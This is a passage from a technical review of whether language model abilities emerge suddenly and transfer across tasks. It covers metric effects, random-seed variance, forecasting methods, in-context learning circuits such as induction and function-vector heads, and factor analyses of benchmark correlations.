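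This weakens the counterexamples without ruling them out. Wei and colleagues tested three tasks with every metric that BIG-Bench provides, including BLEURT, which uses a trained model to judge how close two texts are, and saw a jump on all of them. But Berti and colleagues report that BIG-Bench's developers saw the jumps on chemical elements and modified arithmetic disappear under smoother metrics. Whether these tasks show a sudden jump therefore depends on what counts as partial credit.

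Partial credit may also be the wrong thing to measure. Berti and colleagues give the sum 4237 + 5487 = 9724. A model that answers 2724 is one edit away from the correct answer but wrong by 7,000. Someone who uses a model to add up invoices needs the whole number, so the exact-match column of the table matters most to them. In that column, the model goes from failing most of the time at p = 0.8 to succeeding most of the time at p = 0.95, even though nothing abrupt happened inside it. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the best metric depends on what people want, and they knew of no research on whether human judgements of quality have thresholds.

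### Differences between training runs

Nearly every curve in this dispute comes from a single training run at each model size, because large runs are expensive. Zhao and colleagues instead trained small transformers from hundreds of random seeds. A seed is a number that fixes the network's starting parameters and the order of its training examples. They taught the models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and then tested them on 40-digit numbers.

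At many sizes the runs fell into two groups, depending on whether the model had learned a method that also worked on the longer numbers. The share of successful runs rose gradually with model size. A researcher who trained only one model per size could see either a sudden jump or a gradual improvement, depending on which group each run happened to fall into.

The models still fell into two groups when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact match with a continuous measure, the highest loss on any token in the answer. Each model therefore either had the ability or lacked it, which is not what the metric argument implies. The team also found a true minimum size. Models with one layer never learned to handle longer numbers, however wide they were, and highly successful runs first appeared at three layers. Typical runs succeeded only at sizes above this minimum, so a single curve would have put the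 threshold too high.

They then tried something similar with Qwen2.5, a family of openly available language models. Training a model from scratch many times would have cost too much, so they made 80 copies, reset the last attention layer and output layer of each to a different random state, and trained them further on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. When 5% of the mixture was MMLU, most copies of the 0.5-billion-parameter model scored close to zero. At 10%, they split into two groups, one near zero and one at or above the 25% expected from guessing. Above 20%, all 80 scored around or above the guessing level. Copies of the 1.5-billion-parameter model consistently reached that level with only 10%. This shows that chance can decide whether a small model picks up an ability. It is weaker evidence about frontier models, and much of what the copies learned was how to give a valid answer.

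### Abrupt changes during training

Researchers who look inside models have also found sudden changes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys this work and concludes that the choice of metric explains some but not all of the reported jumps.

Their main example is the induction head, a component that looks for an earlier occurrence of the current text and copies what came next. Given A B C A B, it predicts C. In one set of models, induction heads formed between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training. To measure how much a model gains from having more text to look back on, researchers subtracted the loss at the 50th token of a passage from the loss at the 500th. This difference is a continuous quantity, but it changed abruptly in the same period. The overall loss showed only a small bump.

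A model's overall loss can fall smoothly even when many sudden changes occur during training. According to one theory that Barez and colleagues describe, a model learns many separate things, each abruptly, and the total loss falls smoothly because some of them appear in the training text far more often than others. In one controlled experiment, by contrast, many attention heads improved gradually, but together they produced a sharp change in performance.

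The choice of metric also can't easily explain the results of *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025). According to Berti and colleagues, the study trained models on web text mixed with made-up biographies. The models' knowledge of the biographies changed sharply with model size and with the share of biographies in the mixture, and both changes were visible in the loss. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* tracked several continuous measures of small models' output during training, such as word length and vocabulary, and found that they changed abruptly at the same point in training.

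By contrast, Sun and Wang (2025) analyzed more than 5,700 finished models and found no sharp jump with size on any of twelve benchmarks, according to Berti and colleagues. This is useful evidence about the field as a whole, but pooling so many models could hide jumps. Model families can have very different thresholds for the same task, as GPT-3 and LaMDA did on arithmetic, so an average over many families would rise gradually even if each one jumped.

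### Forecasts from smaller models

If p^L explains a jump, someone with the right measurements should be able to predict it. GPT-3's published scores on three-digit addition allow a rough check. Under the formula, the negative logarithm of accuracy is the total loss on the answer. Accuracy was 0.9% at 6.7 billion parameters and 8.4% at 13 billion, which gives total losses of 4.7 and 2.5. A power law fitted to these two losses predicts 82% accuracy at 175 billion parameters. The actual figure was about 80%, so the jump was roughly predictable from the smaller models' scores.

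This calculation was made with hindsight, and two points can't establish a power law. It also needed scores on addition itself, because nobody could have predicted the result from the general loss alone. The loss on these sums fell almost in inverse proportion to model size, with an exponent of about 0.97, whereas Kaplan and colleagues found an exponent of only 0.076 for text in general.

Small models often succeed too rarely for an ordinary test to detect, which makes emergent abilities hard to predict. The PassUntil method measures these low success rates by sampling answers to a question until one is correct. If that typically takes 1,000 attempts, the success rate is about 0.1%. A forecaster can then track how the rate changes from one small model to the next. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* cites this among the evidence that researchers can predict emergent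 abilities.

Another method, by Snell and colleagues (2024), relies on the fact that fine-tuning on the target task makes the ability appear in weaker models than usual. The team measured how this shift depends on the amount of fine-tuning data and used the result to predict when the ability would appear. Barez and colleagues report that the forecasts worked for models trained with up to four times as much computation. That is a modest increase compared with the step from the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 to the largest one, which took about 14 times as much.

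Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, studied how well the best models do for a given amount of pre-training computation. They collected scores for about 7,000 models on six benchmarks, including 2,400 models that they evaluated themselves. For each benchmark they fitted a boundary that 98% of the models should fall on or below:

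boundary = y₀ + A / (1 + e^−(a + b × log₁₀ C)).

Here C is the computation, y₀ is the lowest value of the curve, A is the height of its rise, and a and b set where and how steeply it rises. At 10^24 operations, the boundary is 83% on a test of following instructions and 54% on MATH Level 5, a set of hard maths problems.

The team fitted each boundary to models from one period and checked it against models from the next. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of new models at or below the boundary was within two percentage points of the intended 98%. On MATH Level 5, newer models kept exceeding the boundary, which rose from 3% to 94% for models with 13 billion parameters between the earliest and latest models in the data. A forecast based on size alone would therefore have been badly wrong.

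The successes are also limited. The average error across all six benchmarks was 2.2 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that ignored computation. Zhang and colleagues tested the boundaries only within the range of computation that both periods covered, so these checks provide no evidence about larger models. The boundary describes the best of many models, and any one model can fall far below it. A more flexible curve did no better than the S-shaped one, which is mild evidence against sudden jumps in the best attainable performance.

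### Forecasts during a training run

A developer may want to know during training when a model will gain an ability. Barez and colleagues warn that researchers found nearly all the early-warning signs in the literature after training and then looked back through saved copies of the model.

Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, forecast the emergence of an ability, though only for induction in small models. Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers that differed only in their random seed, and they acquired induction after 5,650 to 7,400 training steps. Each model first formed a simpler component that attends to the previous token, typically 975 steps earlier. The order in which the models formed this component matched the order in which they acquired induction almost perfectly, with a rank correlation of 0.977. A rule based on the training loss ranked the models equally well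 but gave only 50 steps' notice, when the change was already under way.

Howe then fixed the rule, published it and tested it on new runs. The rule forecast a 300-step window, and the ability appeared within it in 10 of 10 runs with a wider model and in 9 of 10 with a different artificial language.

Howe also looked for cases where the rule fails and found two. First, halving the learning rate, which controls how much the parameters change at each step, more than doubled the gap between precursor and ability. A proportional rule worked better. Across 80 runs, the precursor typically appeared about 84% of the way to the ability, and this version passed a test on five new runs. Second, the rule gave false alarms in a language where attending to the previous token is useful even without induction. There, the precursor appeared in all ten models that Howe had prevented from learning induction.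 Also requiring an early sign in the model's behaviour removed these false alarms.

This is good evidence that an abrupt change can be predictable, although the original debate treated abruptness and unpredictability as going together. It doesn't yet give frontier developers a way to predict such changes. Howe points out that most abilities of concern have no known precursor. Frontier developers also train each model only once, so they can't estimate the false alarm rate from comparison runs that lack the ability.

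### Forecasts for frontier models

Developers often don't publish how much computation they used to train their largest models, which is a problem for forecasts that rely on it. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) audited the data behind such forecasts and found no training computation figure for 19 of 27 closed models, including every one from 2026.

Many forecasters extrapolate trends over time instead, but a change in training methods can alter those trends. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks into a single capabilities index. Since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, the highest score on this index has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. The faster rise has been linear, but a forecast that extended the slower trend would have become increasingly inaccurate.

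Recent forecasts have both underestimated and overestimated AI progress. In January 2026, a researcher at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, predicted the length of software tasks that models would be able to complete half the time by the end of the year. Length here means the time a human expert would need. A month later, in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), the same researcher judged the software forecasts much too conservative. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) adds that a mathematics prediction, that AI would not get a paper into a top journal, also seemed to have failed, but was ambiguous on closer inspection. The scenario *AI 2027* overestimated the pace of progress. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) puts progress on the scenario's quantitative measures at about 65% of the predicted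 pace.

These misses don't show that abilities appear suddenly. A forecaster who guesses the wrong speed for a perfectly steady trend will also be surprised.

### What this settles about suddenness and transfer

Schaeffer and colleagues established that a jump in exact match or multiple-choice accuracy is not enough to show that a model changed abruptly. *From Approximation to Emergence* lists checks that researchers should make before claiming that it did. These include using a continuous score, separating easy questions from hard ones, varying the prompts and looking for internal changes that come before the jump. But some abrupt changes pass such checks, at least in small models and during training. Barez and colleagues regard it as an open question which jumps in behaviour reflect a real change in a model's internal mechanisms.

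None of this is evidence about whether an ability transfers. The p^L formula can account for GPT-3's sharp rise on three-digit sums, where its final accuracy of 80% implies about 93% per digit. At the same accuracy per digit, the model would have got about 74% of four-digit sums and 69% of five-digit sums right, but it got only 25% and 10%.

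## How a model does a task from examples or instructions alone

A task-independent ability is one that a model can use on many tasks, including tasks it wasn't trained on. To show that a model has such an ability, researchers need to see the model succeed on tasks that its training text could not have contained. They also need evidence that the model uses the same parts of its network for each task, which test scores alone can't provide.

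In-context learning is the best-supported candidate explanation for emergent abilities, because the same network can translate, add numbers or sort film reviews depending only on the examples in its prompt. *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI* (Bonial, Torgbi and Tayyar Madabushi, 2026) cites Lu and colleagues (2024), who explain emergent abilities as in-context learning that grows more powerful with scale. If that is right, many of the 137 abilities on Wei's list are uses of one ability.

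### Completing a repeated pattern

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks in which each token has its own list of numbers that every layer updates. Components called attention heads move information between these lists. A head gives each earlier token a weight and copies information mainly from the tokens with the highest weights.

An induction head completes patterns of the form [A][B] ... [A] → [B] with the help of a head in an earlier layer. Suppose the name "Michael Jordan" appears early in a text and "Michael" appears again. The earlier head adds to each token a record of the token before it, so "Jordan" is marked as following "Michael". When the text reaches the second "Michael", the induction head finds the token with the matching record and makes "Jordan" more probable as the next word. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025)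 points out that this is a general procedure, not a learned association between two particular words. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) proposed that such heads play a major role in in-context learning generally, in large models as well as tiny ones.

In *Illusion or Algorithm?*, Niu, Dutta and colleagues (2025) tested copying with random tokens, which no training text would contain in the same order, so a model could not succeed by reciting memorised text. They showed models ten random tokens and a target, then some filler, then the same ten tokens again. In Pythia, a family of openly available models, the version with 160 million parameters supplied the target 52% of the time. The 410-million version did so 99% of the time, and the 12-billion version 99.9%.

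But at every size, the models were less accurate on rarer tokens, so they weren't running a procedure that treats all tokens alike either. Further training narrowed the gap without closing it. Niu and colleagues roughly estimated rarity from a token's place in the vocabulary list. Small changes to the task also lowered accuracy a lot. When the team inserted ten unrelated tokens into the pattern, different ones each time it appeared, the largest model's accuracy fell to 71%. Given examples, it correctly copied the last of four random tokens 90% of the time, but the second only 22% of the time. Llama 3.1 8B, a newer model, scored 99% and 40% on the same two tasks.

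Researchers disagree about how much induction heads contribute to in-context learning. Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, disabled a few of them in models with 8 and 20 billion parameters. Performance on abstract patterns fell by up to about 32%, close to random guessing. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, argue that function-vector heads produce effects attributed to induction heads in such experiments. A function vector is a compact internal signal that represents a task. To find the heads that carry it, they averaged each head's output over many prompts for one task, inserted this average into prompts with shuffled answers, and measured how far it restored the right answer.

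Yin and Steinhardt studied 12 models with up to 7 billion parameters and found that removing function-vector heads sharply reduced few-shot accuracy. In models above a billion parameters, removing induction heads while sparing the strongest function-vector heads reduced accuracy about as much as removing heads at random. Some heads serve both functions, which probably misled earlier researchers. Many function-vector heads began training as induction heads, but none changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt speculate that the simple copying done by induction heads helps a network learn the more complex function-vector mechanism.

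Adding a function vector to a model can make it do a task with no examples in the prompt. An instruction might work by producing a similar signal, but these experiments didn't test that.

### Inferring a rule

Bonial and colleagues illustrate in-context learning with this prompt:

1 + 3 = 5; 7 + 12 = 20; 8 + 3 =

Llama 3 70B, a base model, answers 12. Copying what followed "+ 3 =" earlier would give 5, and ordinary addition would give 11. The intended way to get 12 is to infer that each answer is one more than the sum and apply that rule to the new numbers. A single prompt is weak evidence that the model did this, especially because 12 already appears in the prompt.

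Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, tested the same rule more carefully. They gave up to 32 examples to six models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, used numbers up to 999, and left out any question whose answer matched an example's answer. Every model improved with more examples. Llama 3 8B and Phi-4 were nearly perfect with eight examples.

The team then traced the calculation through one of the six models, Gemma 2 9B. If Llama 3 70B works the same way, it handles the prompt above roughly like this:

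1. After "1 + 3 =", the early layers prepare the ordinary answer, 4.
2. The next token is 5. Heads that attend to the previous token register the mismatch.
3. After "8 + 3 =", the early layers prepare 11. A second group of heads retrieves the mismatches from the examples and supplies the function "+1".
4. Heads in the last two layers combine this information, and 12 becomes the most probable answer.

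This resembles an induction head, except that the heads carry over a function instead of a token. Each head supplies only part of the function. For example, given a number x, one head makes x + 1 more probable, while another makes x less probable.

When Ye and colleagues disabled six of these heads, accuracy on the altered sums fell from 86% to 0%, and the model gave the ordinary sum every time. Disabling six random heads changed little. The same six heads helped the model shift multiple-choice answers by one letter, encode letters in a simple cipher and add in base 8. This is direct evidence that one mechanism serves several tasks, although all of them involve some kind of shift. In base 8, the heads produced a faulty shortcut in which the model seemed to add 2 to some digits of the ordinary sum. It got this adjustment wrong in more than 80% of the cases that needed one.

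Models can also infer non-numerical rules. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3 70B two examples of an ABA or ABB pattern made of arbitrary tokens. The model completed a third correctly 95% of the time. The three-stage mechanism that Berti and colleagues describe comes from this study. In its main experiment, the same token played role A in one prompt and role B in another. Copying the output of certain attention heads from one prompt to the other pushed the model towards the answer that the other rule required, so those heads must have carried the token's role in the pattern and not just its identity.

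### Recognising a familiar task and learning a new one

A good few-shot score doesn't prove that a model learned a rule from the examples. Given film reviews labelled "positive" and "negative", the model may recognise a familiar kind of task and ignore which label goes with which review. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (Yang, Cho and Inoue, 2025) uses Pan and colleagues' 2023 distinction between task recognition and task learning. Task recognition is identifying the set of possible answers from the examples, and task learning is learning from them which answer goes with which input.

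Yang, Cho and Inoue found largely separate attention heads for task recognition and task learning in models with 3 to 34 billion parameters. The recognition heads push the model's internal state towards the possible labels as a group, and the learning heads turn it towards the correct label. Induction heads contributed mostly to recognition.

Researchers can separate recognition from learning by altering the labels in the examples. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), all the example labels were swapped but answers were still scored against the original labels, so a model that followed the examples should score far below 50%. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% with normal labels to 22.5%, so it had mostly adopted the swapped rule. GPT-3 fell only to about chance, and the smallest models barely changed their answers. Large models also did well with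 the uninformative labels "foo" and "bar". Instruction tuning made models better with "foo" and "bar" but worse at following swapped labels. According to *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023), further training with arbitrary labels restored the ability to follow swapped labels.

Later results for small models conflict. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, Krishna Kumar (2025) gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct eight examples with swapped labels. On two sentiment tests, about 52% of its answers followed the swapped labels, so it had stopped relying on their usual meaning without adopting the new one. The paper's headline figure, a "semantic override rate" of zero, is true by definition, since no answer can match both the correct label and its opposite. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that all its models learned tasks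 with swapped labels, including one with 1.2 billion parameters. Its standard for learning was improvement from the examples, which is easier to meet than getting most answers right. Kumar's eight examples may also have been too few, since the 2023 experiments used 16 for each label.

Invented phrases are a cleaner test because they can't have appeared in training. In an earlier study, Bonial and colleagues gave models one example defining "winking at pringles" as indulging in frivolity, and the models then interpreted new uses of the phrase correctly. The models learned the phrase from the prompt, but it was only a new name for a familiar idea.

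A model may use several mechanisms even within one task. In *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall*, Daniels, Davis and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to resume interrupted sequences of numbers. The models learned to continue a resumed sequence well before they learned to restart it from its label, and they used separate circuits for the two steps. OLMo, an openly available language model, showed a similar gap during training between the first and second tokens of a translation. "In-context learning" may therefore be several abilities that usually work together.

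### The context-directed extrapolation account

Two opposing views dominate the debate over what these results mean. The "stochastic parrot" view, named after a 2021 paper by Bender and colleagues, is that a language model only produces likely sequences of words. The "advanced reasoning" view is that larger models develop a general ability to reason that resembles higher human thought.

Bonial and colleagues, who revised their paper in October 2026, reject both. They propose that models solve tasks by "context-directed extrapolation", meaning that a model extrapolates from its training data and the prompt directs it to the relevant parts. The argument goes as follows:

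- Language models are machine-learning systems, so researchers should assume by default that they solve tasks with "priors", which are regularities extrapolated from training data.
- In a base model, examples in the prompt select the relevant priors.
- After instruction tuning, a prompt can select them without examples.
- In-context learning depends on the training data and can't go beyond what the user's examples demonstrate.
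- Models can therefore understand ideas but not apply them to new problems, which is why they fail some tasks that children find easy.

"Understand" and "apply" are levels in Bloom's taxonomy, a scale educators use to describe learning. A student who can explain what a verb is and recognise familiar ones understands the idea, while a linguist who works out the parts of speech in an unfamiliar language applies it.

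Bonial and colleagues predict that changes to the context that preserve the task's meaning will affect results more than changes that keep its surface form but disrupt the cue that selects the prior. They also predict that when priors are weak or ambiguous, scores on tests of application will vary widely, even if the model still does well on tests of memory and understanding. They say their account is "incomplete" if a model can still apply ideas when adversarial changes to the context rule out training priors.

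The account is limited to text-only language models. Bonial and colleagues exclude agents, models that use tools and hybrid systems, arguing that extra state, feedback and explicit computation can change what a system can do. Some of the AI systems that have solved open mathematical problems fall into these categories, so their successes don't refute the account.

### Do the premises hold?

A language model could learn a general method of reasoning from its training data, so the fact that its abilities come from training isn't evidence that it extrapolates rather than reasons.

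The idea that examples select priors fits the evidence on task recognition well. With a few examples, base models can solve certain logic puzzles that they otherwise fail, such as finding the leftmost of five books from clues about their order. The training text probably contained similar puzzles, and the examples show the model what kind of answer to produce. The idea fits the altered sums less well, because Gemma 2 detected that the answers differed from ordinary addition, worked out by how much, and combined the two steps. Bonial and colleagues also cite the swapped-label results as if they held for models in general, but in the 2023 experiments only large models followed the swapped labels.

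Lu and colleagues found that base models given examples and instruction-tuned models given none solve largely the same tasks. This is consistent with a shared mechanism, but the overlap could also arise because easy tasks are easy for both kinds of model.

Niu and colleagues' result on rare tokens is their best evidence that in-context learning depends on training data, although Tayyar Madabushi is an author of both papers. But a model may represent rare tokens less precisely because it sees them less often, in which case even a fully general copying procedure would make more mistakes with them. The base-8 errors that Ye and colleagues found are better evidence for the account because they come from a separate team and show a model applying a familiar method to a task where it doesn't work.

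The claim that a model can't go beyond the user's examples is the hardest to defend. Bonial and colleagues argue that the user does the applying, by choosing examples that point to the right generalisation, but the prompt of altered sums doesn't include the rule. They define applying as using knowledge on new items when the generalisation is not given, and inferring "+1" from two sums seems to meet that definition on a small scale. Llama 3 70B's 95% on patterns of arbitrary tokens is stronger evidence against their argument, because associations between particular words can't produce that result.

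Their evidence of failure is also dated. In a 2023 study, the best models scored 0.40 at identifying a social blunder in a short story, compared with 0.82 for children aged 9 to 11. Those models were versions of Flan-T5, which are far weaker than current models. The other main source is a 2024 study in which models did worse on unusual variants of familiar tasks.

Bonial and colleagues compare their predictions with published results but report no new experiments to test them. Their prediction about changes to the context also seems backwards. If a cue in the prompt selects the prior, then disrupting that cue should do more harm than rewording the prompt without changing its meaning.

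### Models trained to reason at length

Bonial and colleagues mention reasoning models only briefly and report no tests of them. The one training method they name, group distributional preference optimisation, fits a model to the varied preferences of groups of people. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero differently, using reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers.

They count what a model learns in post-training among its priors, so the account can be stretched to cover reasoning models. In Verma's small experiments, reinforcement learning did not widen the range of problems the model could solve, which is consistent with this extension.

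But a reasoning model writes much of its own context, which undermines the argument that in-context learning is limited to what the user demonstrates. Given the altered sums, the model can write down a possible rule, check it against the examples and try another if the first rule fails. This way, it could find a method that the user never showed it.

Bonial and colleagues exclude agents because they use extra state and explicit computation, but the intermediate results in a long chain of thought provide these too. To be consistent, they should either exclude reasoning models as well, which would leave out many of the best current systems, or explain why written reasoning is different. The studies of attention heads described above don't yet help here, because they examined models without reasoning training.

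### Can an experiment tell extrapolation from reasoning?

Bonial and colleagues concede in an appendix that, for base models, nobody can distinguish their account from the stochastic parrot view. In both views, a base model completes a sequence in the most probable way, and a prompt with examples is just a longer sequence. Bonial and colleagues think the views differ only for instruction-tuned models, which can follow a description of a task.

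Distinguishing extrapolation from reasoning is just as hard. The test requires a task for which training provides no priors, and nobody can guarantee that for a model trained on much of the web. A defender of the account can say that a model learned the "+1" rule because adding one is a common prior, or that it failed because the priors were too weak. Unless researchers measure the priors before the test, the account fits either result.

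Researchers can avoid this problem by controlling all of the training data. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small networks from scratch on ABA and ABB patterns. In some training sets, each token appeared in only one role, so a network could succeed by memorising each token's role instead of learning the rule. They then reversed the roles in the test. Networks trained this way with a vocabulary of 100 tokens did well on ordinary questions but failed the reversed ones, while those with larger vocabularies passed both.

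Li and Webb also replaced the network's internal representation of role A with that of role B, or the reverse, and counted how often the network switched to the other rule's answer. With 100 tokens, it switched 5% of the time after training on two rules and 95% of the time after training on ten. Both kinds of network had reached 95% accuracy on ordinary questions, so accuracy alone did not reveal the difference. Some networks that started with a shortcut developed the abstract representation after much more training. Simpler networks without attention heads also developed it, which suggests that varied training data matters more than the transformer design.

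This is good evidence that a network can learn a rule that doesn't depend on the tokens it was trained on. But all of these networks were trained on the ABA and ABB rules themselves, so a defender of extrapolation could still call those rules priors. In a stricter experiment, the rule would be absent from the training data, and both sides would state beforehand how well they expect the network to do.

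## Whether scores on different tasks share a common cause

Experiments that disable parts of a network, like the one by Ye and colleagues on Gemma 2, cover only a few closely related tasks. For the wide range of tasks people give language models, the main evidence for a common ability is indirect. Models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on others.

The psychologist Charles Spearman noticed the same pattern in people in 1904. Someone who does well on one kind of mental test tends to do well on other kinds, and Spearman proposed a single underlying variable, g or "general intelligence", to explain this. The average correlation between people's scores on different tests is about 0.45 to 0.50, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the scores rise together in a perfectly straight line.

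Researchers now apply Spearman's method to language models, treating each model as a test-taker and each benchmark as a test. They reason that if many tasks draw on one ability, a model with more of it will do better on all of them, so the scores will be correlated. The scores are strongly correlated, but other causes could produce the same correlations, so the correlations alone don't show that the tasks draw on a common ability.

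"General" here refers to a correlation between scores on different tasks, not to high capability. Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, point out that this correlation appears in people at every level of ability, so a group of weak models could show it too. The method also depends on differences between models, so a group of identical models would show no correlation, however able they were.

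### Principal components and factor analysis

On a graph with one axis for each benchmark, each model is a single point. If the scores rise together, the points lie close to a line. Principal component analysis finds the direction in which the points spread out most, called the first principal component, and measures how much of the total spread lies along it. Each later component is the direction of greatest remaining spread at right angles to all the earlier ones.

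When K benchmarks all have the same positive correlation r with one another, the share of the first component is easy to work out. Researchers first rescale each benchmark so that its scores have a variance of 1, which makes the total variance K. The first component then gives every benchmark an equal weight of 1/√K, and the variance along it is 1 + (K − 1)r. Its share of the total is therefore

(1 + (K − 1)r) / K.

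For five benchmarks with r = 0.875, the formula gives 4.5/5, or 90%. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports the same share for 19 models on five benchmarks. Such percentages need careful interpretation, because five unrelated benchmarks would still give 20%, and a moderate correlation of 0.5 gives 60%. With only two benchmarks, the same correlation gives 75%.

Factor analysis is a related method that assumes scores have a hidden cause. In a latent factor model, each score is a weighted sum of one or more hidden abilities, plus an error specific to that test. The weights are called loadings, and the error term covers problems such as confusing instructions or mislabelled answers. Principal component analysis has no such term, so it includes test-specific quirks in the variation to be explained. The percentages of variation explained by the two methods are therefore only roughly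 comparable.

A general factor is a single factor that accounts for much of the variation in scores across benchmarks. Researchers calculate it only from the correlations between scores, so a large general factor summarizes those correlations and isn't extra evidence about what caused them.

### Findings from 2023 and 2024

The first such study of language models found three factors rather than a single dominant one. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found an average correlation of 0.56 between task scores. The three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, language modelling and reasoning, together explained 82% of the variation. Correlations between the factors ranged from 0.22 to 0.51.

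Their statistical model fitted the data poorly, as they expected with so few language models. Seventeen of the 29 language models came from two companies, OpenAI and Cohere, so the sample was far from independent. Instruction-tuned models tended to be better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) but worse at predicting ordinary text (−0.50). If a single ability lay behind all the tasks, instruction tuning should not push two groups of scores in opposite directions.

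Ilić and Gignac used many more models. They took 3,862 from a public leaderboard and removed near-duplicates, which left 591. The average correlation between the 12 tests was 0.73, and a general factor accounted for about 66% of the variation. They had also expected four narrower factors, modelled on a theory of human intelligence, but found only one, which combined knowledge with reading.

Nine of those 12 tests consisted of questions from MMLU, which probably inflated the result. For example, European history and US history correlated at 0.97, as expected for such similar subjects. Ilić and Gignac acknowledged that their tests were narrower than a human intelligence test and didn't cover spatial ability. They named their factor "artificial general ability" and left open whether it reflected intelligence or only achievement, meaning what a model has already learned.

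In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) wanted to use the variation shared across benchmarks for forecasting. They collected scores for 77 base models from 21 families. The first principal component explained nearly 80% of the variation in scores, and the first three together explained about 97%. The first component was close to an average of all the benchmarks, the second emphasised maths and code, and the third emphasised mainly code.

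They then built what they call observational scaling laws. An ordinary scaling law connects computation directly to performance, and researchers have to fit it separately for each model family. An observational scaling law has an intermediate step:

1. A model's capability S is its position on the main components, calculated from its benchmark scores.
2. Within a family, S rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the training computation C: S = θ × log C + ν. The constants θ and ν differ between families, because some turn computation into capability more efficiently.
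3. The score on a harder task follows an S-shaped curve, 1/(1 + e^−(α + βS)), with the same α and β for every family.

In the second step, the straight line explained more than 90% of the variation in the first component within each family. The third step pools all the families, so a forecaster can use data from dozens of models instead of the three to five in a typical family. Ruan and colleagues report that they could predict several "emergent" abilities using only models weaker than Llama 2 7B. They also report predicting GPT-4's performance on agent tasks, in which a model takes a series of actions, using only models weaker than GPT-3.5. The agent result matters more for transfer because the benchmarks used to compute S contained no agent tasks. However, programming scores contributed most to that prediction, so it reflects coding skill more than a general ability.

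### The general factor after reasoning models

All of these studies used models that predate the first reasoning models, released in September 2024. Developers now train some models to work through long chains of thought, others to write code and others to use tools. These differences in training could have weakened the correlations.

In one large recent sample, scores on different benchmarks are still strongly correlated. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks and found that one factor explained 75% of the variation. The benchmarks were more varied than in earlier studies and included competition maths, scientific programming, work in a computer terminal and simulated customer service. The share of variation the factor explained on each benchmark, which is the square of its loading,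 ranged from 59% for the expert questions of Humanity's Last Exam (loading 0.768) to 89% for the graduate-level science questions of GPQA Diamond (loading 0.943).

Krakauer, who also co-wrote the 2025 critique of claims about emergence, reaches a different conclusion by grouping the models by release date. The table gives the first component's share across four benchmarks: MMLU, GSM8K, MATH (competition problems) and HumanEval (short programming tasks). To see what chance would produce, Krakauer repeatedly shuffled each benchmark's scores among the models, which removes any real relationship between the benchmarks. The last column gives the share exceeded in one shuffle out of twenty.

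| Models released | Number of models | Share of first component | Exceeded by 1 in 20 shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% | Too few models to test |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% | 61% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% | 64% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% | Too few models to test |

The "fall of G" in the paper's title is the drop from 92% to 64%, but the 64% figure comes from only four models. Unrelated scores reach 64% one time in twenty with seven models, and would do so more often with four. The figure can't show that the general factor weakened after reasoning models arrived, or even that the four models' scores had anything in common. Krakauer calls the two-factor structure in this period suggestive and says it needs more data.

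The earlier part of the decline has more support. When Krakauer added GPQA Diamond as a fifth benchmark, the share fell from 92% in the second period to 77% in the third, with seven models in each. Krakauer attributes this to developers no longer all following the same approach of larger models and more data. But the average score also rose from 59% to 80% between these periods. As models approach the maximum score on a test, their scores differ less, and chance accounts for more of the remaining differences. This lowers the correlations even if the models' abilities are as closely related as before.

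When Krakauer pooled all the models instead, the first component explained at least 90% of the variance on each of four benchmarks. The pooled figure is high partly because the sample runs from very weak models to very strong ones. The 75% that Haznitrama and colleagues found may be raised by the same effect, since they did not separate their 156 models by date.

Krakauer also subtracted the general factor from the five-benchmark scores. Seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24, and Krakauer concludes that getting better at one kind of task makes a model worse at another. Most of the negative correlation results from the subtraction itself, which leaves each model with five scores that must roughly cancel out, so a model above average on some benchmarks has to be below average on others. If the five benchmarks contribute equally to the general factor,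 the average remaining correlation has to be −1/(5 − 1), or −0.25.

Some pairs of benchmarks did not fit this pattern. After the subtraction, the correlation was still 0.59 between MATH and GPQA Diamond and 0.53 between GSM8K and HumanEval. Hard reasoning and routine step-by-step work may therefore be partly separate abilities. The second component in Ruan and colleagues' data also suggests this.

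### Other reasons why scores rise together

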